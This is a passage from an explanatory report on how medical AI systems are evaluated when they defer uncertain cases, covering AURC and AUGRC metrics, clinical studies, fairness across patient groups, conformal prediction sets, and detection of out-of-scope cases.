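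Both areas reward a system for making fewer errors and for ranking them lower. Traub and colleagues point out that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although it is meant to isolate the ranking. The excess for AUGRC has a simpler form, (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate, where AUROC measures error ranking. In the example, one of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is in the wrong order, so the excess is 1/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.010.

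### Does AURC punish confident errors too much?

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main measure for this kind of test, after finding that error ranking alone could mislead. The ConfidNet method ranked errors better than one that averages many slightly altered runs of the same model, but the second method made the classifier more accurate and did better on AURC, which combines ranking and accuracy. Across a realistic range of image tests, none of the more elaborate methods tested beat plain class probabilities.

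Two years later some of the same researchers, now with Traub, argued that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for these weights, in which an error at rank k contributes (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) / N. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

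AURC can even prefer a system that is worse in both respects, as two more imaginary systems with ten cases each show.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for error ranking | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.242 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.110 | 0.170 |

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in a standard collection of small photographs, where a few confident errors were enough to change the result. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical evaluations could have the same problem, because experts often disagree about the reference standard and a single doubtful label at the top of the ranking can move the AURC a lot. The researchers also compared 13 methods on six sets of images, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods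 on five of the six.

Penalising confident errors has some merit, since a threshold can remove them only by deferring nearly every case. But AURC weights a coverage of 1% as heavily as a coverage of 80%, and no clinic would install a system to answer one case in a hundred. Once a clinic knows roughly what coverage it wants, the selective risk at that coverage is more useful than either area. A method can have a good area but perform worse at the coverage the clinic wants. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that did well at coverages of 50–70%, and so had a good area under its curve, but was worse at 80%.

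Neither AURC nor AUGRC reflects how much harm an error does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one system's errors do more harm. The proof covers any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers, so it also applies to AUGRC.

### What recent clinical studies gave up in coverage

Albzour and Lam's study of Pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer, shows how much ranking can differ between systems of similar accuracy. They trained two small image classifiers on a public set of 917 single-cell images and compared the better one with the average of both. The single model made 31 errors and the average made 25, which was not a significant difference in accuracy.

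When answers were ranked from most to least confident, the single model's first error came after 168 answers and the averaged model's after 668. To avoid every error on these images, a laboratory would have had to defer 82% of them with the single model but only 27% with the averaged one. Averaging also lowered the AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022, although it made calibration slightly worse.

However, the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells and the single model missed 10. Albzour and Lam note that a missed abnormality is the more serious error in screening. AURC does not distinguish it from a false alarm. Nearly three quarters of the images show abnormal cells, whereas most cells in real screening are normal, so the coverage figures may not hold in a clinic.

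In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested a model that deferred cases much less often. The model, which reads both images and text, sorted 1,000 MRI slices into three types of tumour and "no tumour", making 34 errors. It deferred a slice if its confidence was below 0.6 or if its probabilities were spread widely over the four classes. It deferred only 18 slices, 12 of which it had got wrong.

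Coverage was therefore 98.2%, and the error rate fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. The lowest rate any rule could have reached by deferring 18 slices was 1.63%, so this rule achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction. It left 22 of the 34 errors in place. Most of those were probably less dangerous than they sound, since 33 of the 34 were mix-ups between tumour types and only one was a missed tumour.

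*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the clinic notes of Ugandan children with epilepsy and recommends a combination of drugs. The system learned from 50 patients by repeatedly revising its own instructions, and it bases its confidence on how consistently several versions of those instructions lead to the same recommendation. The researchers tested it on two groups of patients, and the table shows how often its first choice matched the treating doctor's prescription.

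| Cases answered | Cohort A: agreement / coverage | Cohort B: agreement / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 97% / 14% | 99% / 18% |
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 94% / 33% | 96% / 40% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 | 86% / 56% | 92% / 56% |
| All cases | 70% / 100% | 75% / 100% |

The system reached 97% agreement in cohort A only by deferring 86% of visits. The abstract highlights 99% precision on the most confident quarter of cases and 95% on the most confident half, but those figures come from cohort B. In cohort A they are 96% and 90%. "Precision" means agreement with the doctor, who could prescribe only drugs that were available and affordable, so it does not show that the recommendation was the best treatment. The system did much better on visits where the doctor prescribed a single drug, and the 14% it did not defer may be mostly those easier visits.

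*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) falls between these extremes. The study classified 5,000 orthopaedic notes written in English, Hindi or Punjabi. Its system was 84.4% accurate on the 72.3% of notes it answered, and 71.5% accurate when it answered all of them.

The next table compares these results with Li's. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of deferred cases that the system would have got wrong.

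| Task | Coverage | Error rate on all cases | Error rate on answered cases | Deferred cases that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smears, single model | 18.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 4% |
| Pap smears, averaged model | 72.8% | 2.7% | 0% | 10% |
| Brain-tumour MRI | 98.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Epilepsy drugs, cohort A | 14% | 30% | 3% | about 34% |
| Orthopaedic notes | 72.3% | 28.5% | 15.6% | about 62% |
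| Reports of clinical trials | 80% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 26% |

Chow's weighting of errors and deferrals can be used to interpret the last column. If clinicians handle the deferred cases correctly, deferral is worthwhile overall when the share of errors among those cases is higher than d. With d at 0.05, deferring 27% of the Pap smears is worthwhile, but the burden of deferring 82% outweighs the errors it prevents. The single model would do better with a lower threshold that let a few errors through.

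### Why the published figures can be too good

Researchers chose many of these thresholds using the same cases on which they reported their results. In the ten-case example, the system makes no errors at 60% coverage, but the evaluator knows to stop there only because the seventh answer was wrong. The error-free coverage in the Pap smear study has the same weakness. Alshamlan could not establish which images were used to choose the thresholds and warns that they may have been the test images. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs on the held-out data and that a clinic would have to fix a threshold before use.

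Other researchers have avoided the problem. Li registered a deferral rate of 20% before running the model on the test questions. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) used separate cases to choose a threshold for a language model that judges lung nodules from written descriptions. The language model answered 76.5% of cases and passed the rest to a specialised image model. Even a threshold chosen in advance can give different coverage in different cohorts. In the epilepsy study, a threshold of 0.90 gave a coverage of 33% in one cohort and 40% in the other.

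Researchers also calculate AURC in several ways. Albzour and Lam join the points of the curve with straight lines, measure the area from the first point to the last and divide by the width. For the ten-case example, this gives 0.071 instead of 0.079, or 0.064 without the division. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, reports a "relative AURC" instead. AUGRC varies too. Traub and colleagues' formula gives 0.055 for the example and 0.045 for a perfect ranking, though the difference is still 0.010. Areas can be compared within a study, but comparisons between studies may mislead.

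Tied scores are another source of variation, especially for language models that state the same confidence for almost every case. No threshold can separate tied cases, so their order in the file could change the AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore uses the average risk over random orderings of the tied cases.

Small studies often divide their data into five parts, or folds, and train five models, each tested on the part left out of its training. The evaluator can then average the five AURCs or pool all the answers into one ranking. For Albzour and Lam's single model, the average is 0.0045 and the pooled figure is 0.0072. Pooling mixes scores from five separately trained and adjusted models, so a score of 0.97 from one may not mean the same as 0.97 from another. Averaging is closer to a hospital's situation, because a hospital would install one model. The headline coverages of 18.3% and 72.8%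 come from the pooled ranking.

Accuracy after deferral can be confusing because it depends on how deferred cases are counted. In Alshamlan's records, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 96.0% once the model could defer, because the second figure counted all 18 deferred slices as not correct. Accuracy on the 982 slices the model answered was 97.8%.

At low coverage, a system gives few answers and makes very few errors, so its error rate is uncertain. A single model that makes no errors in 168 answers could still have a true error rate of almost 2%. Cohort A in the epilepsy study had 262 patients left for testing, with up to three visits each, so the 14% of visits where the model was confident amount to at most 110 visits and about three disagreements. Two more disagreements would have lowered the agreement from 97% to about 95%.

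### Which patients does deferral help?

Deferral can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. In the X-ray task, the model had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of the disease. It then tends to miss the effusion in patients who have no tube or other device. Detection matters most for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

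Such a model is often confidently wrong when there is no tube, and a confidence threshold does not catch those errors. The following invented figures for 1,000 patients with an effusion illustrate this.

| | Right, answering all cases | Right, after deferral | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube visible | 760 of 800 (95%) | 640 of 650 (98%) | 81% |
| No tube | 90 of 200 (45%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50% |
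| All patients | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 680 of 750 (91%) | 75% |

Overall accuracy rises by six points while accuracy for patients without a tube falls by five. These patients also have to wait for a clinician more often.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy improved on all five collections as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy did not always improve. In a task about hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell steadily. On the chest X-rays and two other collections, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a task on the logic of sentence pairs, every group improved, but the gap between groups widened. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

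The researchers also proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, deferral raises a group's accuracy if the system is right on more than half of that group's cases before any deferral, and lowers it otherwise. This suggests narrowing the accuracy gap between groups before adding deferral. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, deferral improved accuracy for all groups. That training requires a group label for every training case, which hospitals may not have.

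Unequal coverage across groups can be a problem even if the answers are equally accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data, so these groups lose the system's help more often. Some deferral rules could directly add to this inequality. For example, Ali and colleagues' rule defers a note if its language seems risky to interpret, so it could defer more often for patients whose notes are in Hindi or Punjabi.

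There is less direct evidence from medicine. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that studies of chest X-ray systems have repeatedly found differences in sensitivity between patient groups. Deferral can widen existing gaps like these. But *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that existing benchmarks for medical images test fairness or deferral, but not both. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that fairness checks on abstention usually cover only broad groups and can miss differences between smaller ones. For now, a hospital that wants to know how deferral affects its patients will probably have to measure coverage and selective risk for each group itself.

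## Can a system guarantee how often it will miss the right answer?

A confidence threshold decides which cases a system answers, but on its own it carries no promise about how many of those answers will be wrong. Conformal prediction does offer a promise, because it lets the system give more than one answer. Instead of "pneumonia", the output might be "pneumonia or heart failure". Such a list is called a prediction set, and the developer chooses in advance how often the sets should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. The share of sets that do contain it is the containment rate. (Technical papers usually call this "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the share of cases a system answers.)

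### From probabilities to a list of answers

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model that gives each possible answer a probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it in four steps.

1. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
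2. For each one, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error allowance.
4. For a new patient, the system computes the same score for every possible answer and lists those at or below the threshold.

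With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. For a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.02, it lists the first two.

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. This holds even for a poor model, whose high calibration scores raise the threshold and make the sets longer.

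Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed a cumulative score instead. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the one being scored, so the same patient's answers score 0.70, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.00. If calibration with this score gives a threshold of 0.95, two answers fall under it. Many programs also include the next answer, which takes the total past the threshold, so that a set is never empty, and this patient would then get three answers. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler score gives the shortest sets on average but tends to leave out the right answer too often in difficult groups of patients, and that the cumulative score is meant to prevent this.

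### When should a set lead to deferral?

The number of answers in a set can serve as an uncertainty flag. If a set has several answers, the system could not narrow them down to one at the promised error rate. MedAbstain, a test of whether language models decline medical questions, uses this number as a flag.

Whether the system should defer depends on how the listed answers differ. Two diagnoses with the same treatment may need no further review, but a set containing both "benign" and "cancer" does not settle whether the patient has cancer. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) suggest referring a patient whenever the worst grade in the set reaches a chosen level, but they have not tried this rule in a clinic. For metastatic lung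 cancer, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026) interprets an ambiguous set as a reason for closer monitoring or further tests, not for a change of treatment.

An empty set means that no answer met the threshold. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) says that this typically happens when a case is very different from the training data. With the simpler score, it can also happen when two answers have similar probabilities. For example, an accurate model might have a threshold of 0.30, so that only answers with a probability of at least 70% qualify. If it gave one diagnosis a probability of 55% and another 45%, the set would be empty. The system should defer in either situation. The system in *High performance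 white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* sends both empty and multiple-answer sets to a pathologist.

Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two possible answers, because a set with both rules nothing out. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this when they grouped seven skin conditions into "benign" and "malignant". As they raised the target, more sets contained both.

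### What exactly does the guarantee promise?

The guarantee holds on average, across patients like those in the calibration data and across all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true containment rate for any one sample usually lies between about 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to 88–92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 is enough for most purposes.

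As with calibration error, a good average can hide a group for whom the system does badly. Suppose the containment rate is 95% in a common group, which makes up 90% of patients, and 45% in a rare one. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the system meets a 90% guarantee. At a clinic where half the patients belong to the rare group, the same system would average only 70%.

The guarantee doesn't hold for each disease separately either. In Mehrtens and colleagues' skin images, the overall containment rate met the target only because the rate for ordinary moles exceeded it. The rate for every other condition, including melanoma, fell short.

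The guarantee also doesn't cover how often a set with only one answer is right. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system with two possible answers can reach 90% in very different ways, as in these two imaginary systems with 100 cases each.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, right | 80 | 0 |
| Single answer, wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Both answers listed | 10 | 90 |
| Containment rate | 90% | 90% |
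| Single answers that are right | 89% | 0% |

Real systems seldom resemble System Q, because a model's more confident answers are usually more accurate, but conformal prediction does not guarantee that they will be. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore object to studies that use conformal prediction to pick out reliable answers. They recommend methods that set a threshold to control selective risk directly.

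### Calibrating each group separately

A developer can extend the guarantee to each patient group by calibrating only on that group's patients. They can also do this for each diagnosis by calibrating only on cases where that diagnosis was correct. Researchers call both methods Mondrian conformal prediction.

This requires more calibration data. An error allowance of 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases in every group, and 5% requires at least 19. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the system can meet the guarantee only by listing every answer. Even 9 cases give weak protection. The group's containment rate would average 90% over many possible calibration samples, but it would be below 72% for one sample in 20.

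In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a threshold shared by all patients with group-specific thresholds for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers, where the system gives ranges of values instead of lists of answers. They looked at high-risk groups, such as people with severe symptoms. A standard method fell short of the target containment rate in 57 of 68 checks. In the abstract, they attribute all 57 shortfalls to the shared threshold, but in the detailed results, group-specific thresholds often did worse. For people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant in one cohort, the containment rate at a 90% target was 87% with the shared threshold and 56% with the group-specific one.

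This happened because each calibration set in that cohort had about 73 patients, few of whom had two copies. When a group was too small for a proper threshold, the researchers used its largest score. For a group of n patients, that gives an expected containment rate of n/(n + 1), or 67% for two patients.

The shared threshold had a different weakness, which more data would not fix. Large errors were more common in forecasts for some high-risk patients, so a threshold suited to the whole population was too low for them. Groups defined by genetic risk or severity fell an average of 6.1 percentage points short of the target, while groups defined by sex, age, education or race met it on average. A fairness check limited to demographic groups could therefore have missed most of the problem.

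Zhong and colleagues improved the results by pooling calibration scores from several rounds of training and keeping each group's threshold at or above the shared one. The containment rate for people with two APOE4 copies rose to 91%, and the ranges were about 1.6 times as wide as those from a shared threshold. Group-specific thresholds require knowing which groups matter, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that does not depend on known sensitive attributes.

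### Prostate biopsies at the same hospital and elsewhere

Olsson and colleagues applied conformal prediction to an AI system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. They calibrated it separately for benign and cancerous tissue, with a target of 99.9%. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the AI alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction, it made one error and listed both answers for 175 biopsies (22%), which would go to a pathologist. The AI alone got at most 14 of those 175 wrong, so at least 92% of the reviews would not have prevented an error.

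The target was also stricter than the data could support. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration cases for each answer, and the study had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. The 366 cancer biopsies are enough for a guarantee of about 99.7%.

The researchers then tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue. Errors fell from 44 to 3, mainly because the system flagged 143 cases (80%) for human review. Of the 108 benign samples, most of which can be mistaken for cancer, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer.

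The guarantee failed when the slides came from a different scanner or laboratory, and error rates rose above the allowed level. However, small samples were enough to reveal the change: 49 slides for a new scanner, and 10 and 12 for two hospitals where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

More recent studies show the same pattern. On data from the same source, containment rates are usually close to target, as *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* found with the records of multiple sclerosis patients. Hasan and colleagues calibrated their retinopathy models on images from one Indian eye hospital and tested them on 455 images from another clinic. The table shows one model's results at a 90% target. The "adjacent grades" method is a version of the cumulative score that never skips a grade.

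| Score | Containment, same source | Containment, other clinic | Severe disease, other clinic | Average set size, same source / other clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus probability | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.20 / 1.39 |
| Cumulative | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.36 / 1.65 |
| Adjacent grades | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.51 / 1.87 |

The model did worst on severe disease, which made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of those at the other clinic. With the simplest score, the share of misses rose from under 10% to 34%, but the average set grew by only 0.19 answers, so the size of the sets gave little sign of the increase.

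A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating the system on its own patients, but it may then find the system less useful than it seemed. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (Chutani and Yalavarthy, 2026) applied models trained on a large multi-centre collection of retinal scans to scans from a hospital in Tehran. ResNet18, a standard model, gave a single answer for 95% of scans, but its containment rate was 80% against a target of 95%. Recalibrating on 10% of the hospital's patients returned the containment rate to 95% but reduced the share of scans given a single answer to 30%.

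Statistical corrections that need no local answers are less dependable. If only the mix of patients has changed, a developer can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. This cannot help if the same findings now point to a different answer. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, containment stayed at about 85% even with such a correction, short of the 95% target.

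### How should an evaluator check the promise?

An evaluator should first measure the containment rate on patients whose data were not used in training or calibration, then break it down by hospital, scanner, diagnosis, severity and patient group. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest rate in any group. Results for small groups need a margin of error, because with 40 test cases, a system whose true rate is 90% could easily score anywhere from about 80% to 98%.

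Evaluators should report set sizes alongside these rates, because a system can include the right answer every time by listing every possible answer. They should also report how many sets have a single answer and how many of those answers are right. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), two kidney disease models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients at a new hospital. Their sets contained the right answer for only about 24% of patients, so roughly three quarters of the single answers were wrong.

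If several experts have labelled each case, the evaluator can also check whether the extra answers in a set are plausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) did this with four experts and 438 image tiles from cervical smears. At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label 89–98% of the time, depending on the model and method. But only 18–34% of the sets matched the full list of labels the experts had given. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses should therefore not assume that an expert would consider all three.

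Hagos and colleagues also gave their three models images of bone marrow, which none had been trained to read. Only one model produced larger prediction sets. Set size is therefore not a reliable sign that a case is out of scope. A system that uses conformal prediction to detect out-of-scope cases, as the COMPOSER sepsis system does, needs a score designed for that purpose.

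## Can a system tell that a case lies outside its intended use?

Confidence thresholds and prediction sets work best when new patients resemble those whose data the developer used to build and calibrate the system. Finding patients who differ from them is a separate task, called out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each case an unfamiliarity score, and the system defers the case if the score exceeds a threshold.

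Such a detector compares a case with the training data, which is not the same as checking it against the intended use. For example, a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy is outside IDx-DR's intended use, but the patient's retinal photograph may look just like the photographs of diseased retinas in the training data.

### What makes a case unfamiliar?

| What is different | Example | Where the difference shows |
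|---|---|---|
| Body part or type of scan | A knee X-ray sent to a chest model | The whole image, and usually the file's label |
| Image quality | A retina photographed through a cataract | Most of the image |
| Equipment | Slides from a new scanner | Colour and sharpness throughout the image |
| Population | A child's scan sent to an adult model | Sometimes the image, sometimes only the patient's record |
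| Disease | A tumour type absent from the training data | Often a small part of the image |

Patients from an unfamiliar population can be hard to spot because there may be nothing visibly wrong with the image. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an Australian study of a system trained on retinal images from Chinese patients. The system's specificity was lower for Aboriginal Australians than for other patients.

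A disease absent from training is usually the hardest of the five to detect. The organ, scanner and hospital are all familiar, so most of the image matches the training data. The model has also learned only the features that separate the diseases in its training data, and may discard the detail that distinguishes a new one. Developers also cannot tune a detector on examples of a disease they did not expect.

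### Four ways to detect unfamiliar cases

The simplest method is to check the input before the model reads it. A rule can reject a patient under 18 or a file labelled "knee", and a separate program can judge image quality. LumineticsGo, a retinal screening system from the maker of IDx-DR, has its own AI component for judging image quality, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

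How many unusable images a quality check catches depends on its cut-off. RetCAD rates images from 0 to 100 and marks those below 25 as unfit for analysis. Poschkamp and colleagues had an ophthalmologist rate 260 eyes, and the images judged uninterpretable had an average RetCAD score of 32, so many of them would have passed. Input checks also catch only the faults that someone thought to check for.

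A second method treats a low top-class probability as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. It needs no extra software, but it relies on the model spreading its probability over several classes when the input is unfamiliar. A classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on, as with the knee X-ray, and may give nearly all its probability to one of them.

Developers can also check whether the models in an ensemble, a group trained for the same task, disagree about a case. Training makes the models agree on familiar cases, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones unless they share the same gaps. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this method with less computation by running a single model several times with random parts switched off.

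The fourth method measures distance from the training data. Before an image classifier produces class probabilities, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. The developer records the features of the training images and calculates their average for each class, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the features vary together. For a new image with features x, the Mahalanobis distance from a class is

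D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

and the distance from the nearest class serves as the unfamiliarity score. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula simply counts standard deviations. Suppose that a class averages 50 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 10, and 20 on another, with a standard deviation of 1. An image with values of 60 and 24 is one standard deviation away on the first and four on the second, so D = √(1² + 4²) = 4.1. The second feature dominates although its raw difference is smaller.

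### How many of the flags would be correct?

Evaluators usually report two measures of detection. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-scope case has a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen in-scope case. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) is the share of in-scope cases that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope cases.

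Neither measure depends on how common out-of-scope cases are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose that a hospital sends 10,000 scans to a system and 100 of them are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of those and falsely flags 5% of the rest raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. In general,

share of correct flags = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

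where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of cases that are out of scope. If only 1 scan in 1,000 were out of scope, the same detector would be correct in about 2% of its flags. To make half its flags correct in the original example, it would need a false-alarm rate below 1%.

### Which detectors work on medical images?

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, testing 24 detectors on 14 datasets. All of the detectors work with an already trained classifier. The researchers built three classifiers: one identifies dividing cells in tumour slides, one names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain MRI. The table shows results for five of the detectors on the benchmark's "near" cases, such as other tumours, unfamiliar instruments and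 brains damaged by strokes.

| Detector | AUROC: cells | AUROC: surgery | AUROC: brain | Average AUROC | Average false-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all layers of the model | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Distance, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 51% |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 63% |
| Low class probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 92% |
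| Dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 92% |

(Gutbrod and colleagues describe their threshold as one that classifies 95% of in-scope images correctly. But every false-alarm rate they give for a single set of cell images is a multiple of 1/251, and there were 251 in-scope cell images, so the figures fit the definition used here.)

Low class probability was little better than chance as a sign that an image was out of scope, and in one test it was worse. When the surgical classifier labelled an in-scope image "grasper", its average probability was 79%. It gave the same label, with an average probability of 94%, to many images from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never seen. The classifier apparently used "grasper" for any instrument that did not fit another class. On the pig images, detectors based on class probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.34, so they usually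 rated the unfamiliar images as more familiar than in-scope ones.

Detectors based on class probabilities do better on everyday photographs, so a developer who relies on a general benchmark may choose a detector that works poorly on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make distances between features more informative.

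### Why easy test cases flatter a detector

The best detector's average of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because in the test on tumour cells its results depended almost entirely on whether the equipment had changed.

| Difference from the training images | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different medical application | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mainly the scanner | 0.99–1.00 | 1–4% |
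| Tumour type and equipment | 0.99–1.00 | 1–2% |
| Tumour type only | 0.72–0.74 | 84–87% |

Five of the seven sets of "near" cell images differed from the training images in both tumour type and equipment, and they raised the average for the seven to 0.92. In the two sets from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images, the detector would have had to flag more than four in five ordinary images to catch 95% of the images of the new tumour type. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the detector uses the model's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and a change of scanner alters both. The researchers also tuned the detector on examples from the same out-of-scope datasets, which a hospital would not have.

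Each kind of test set therefore supports a different conclusion. Separating brain scans from heart scans shows only that a detector can catch a misrouted file. A detector that flags images from a new scanner is sensitive to equipment, but the classifier may still read those images well, which would make the flags unnecessary.

Withholding a disease from training comes closest to the clinical problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) withholds some of the classes in each dataset from training. But where a dataset has only two classes, healthy and diseased, the detector only has to tell sick patients from healthy ones, so it could pass the test and still miss a rare disease among common ones. The two sets that differed only in tumour type are a better model of the clinical problem.

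### Unfamiliar cases are not always wrong answers

A model may be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a familiar one. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) report figures for both kinds of case in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*. They trained ensembles of five models to distinguish abnormal from normal findings in 6,746 images of the digestive tract. In one experiment, they split the images into training and test sets at random. In the other, they trained only on images with the most common resolution and tested on the rest, to simulate a change of equipment.

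| | Random split | New resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,350 | 5,909 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Sensitivity | 94.5% | 41.7% |
| AUROC for abnormal against normal | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Average uncertainty when right | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Average uncertainty when wrong | 0.509 | 0.406 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 5,909 images with new resolutions, although the models were right about roughly 4,040 of them. It would flag none of the images in the random split, where the models made about 46 errors. A clinic needs such a detector to find out whether its patients or equipment have changed, but to catch errors it needs a score that ranks images by how likely the models are to be wrong.

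The uncertainty in the table is entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it divides the probability evenly. Entropy predicted errors less well on the unfamiliar images. The gap in entropy between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.41 to 0.12, and the reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65 for ranking errors. Wrong answers also had lower entropy than in the random split, so a threshold chosen on familiar images might miss more of them. Deferring the most uncertain 75% of images raised accuracy on the rest to 85%, but the models still found only 61% of the abnormal images in that remainder.

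Resolution alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. The second experiment had 837 images for training and validation, compared with about 5,400 in the first, and resolution may be correlated with the device or the part of the body. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues call the second experiment a stress test and say it cannot replace testing at other hospitals.

Entropy also cannot show whether a model is uncertain because a case is ambiguous or because it is new. The models were most uncertain about the mildest grade of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The researchers attribute this to subtle signs on which experts often disagree. But the models had not trained on any images of that grade, because all 35 in the dataset were in the test set.

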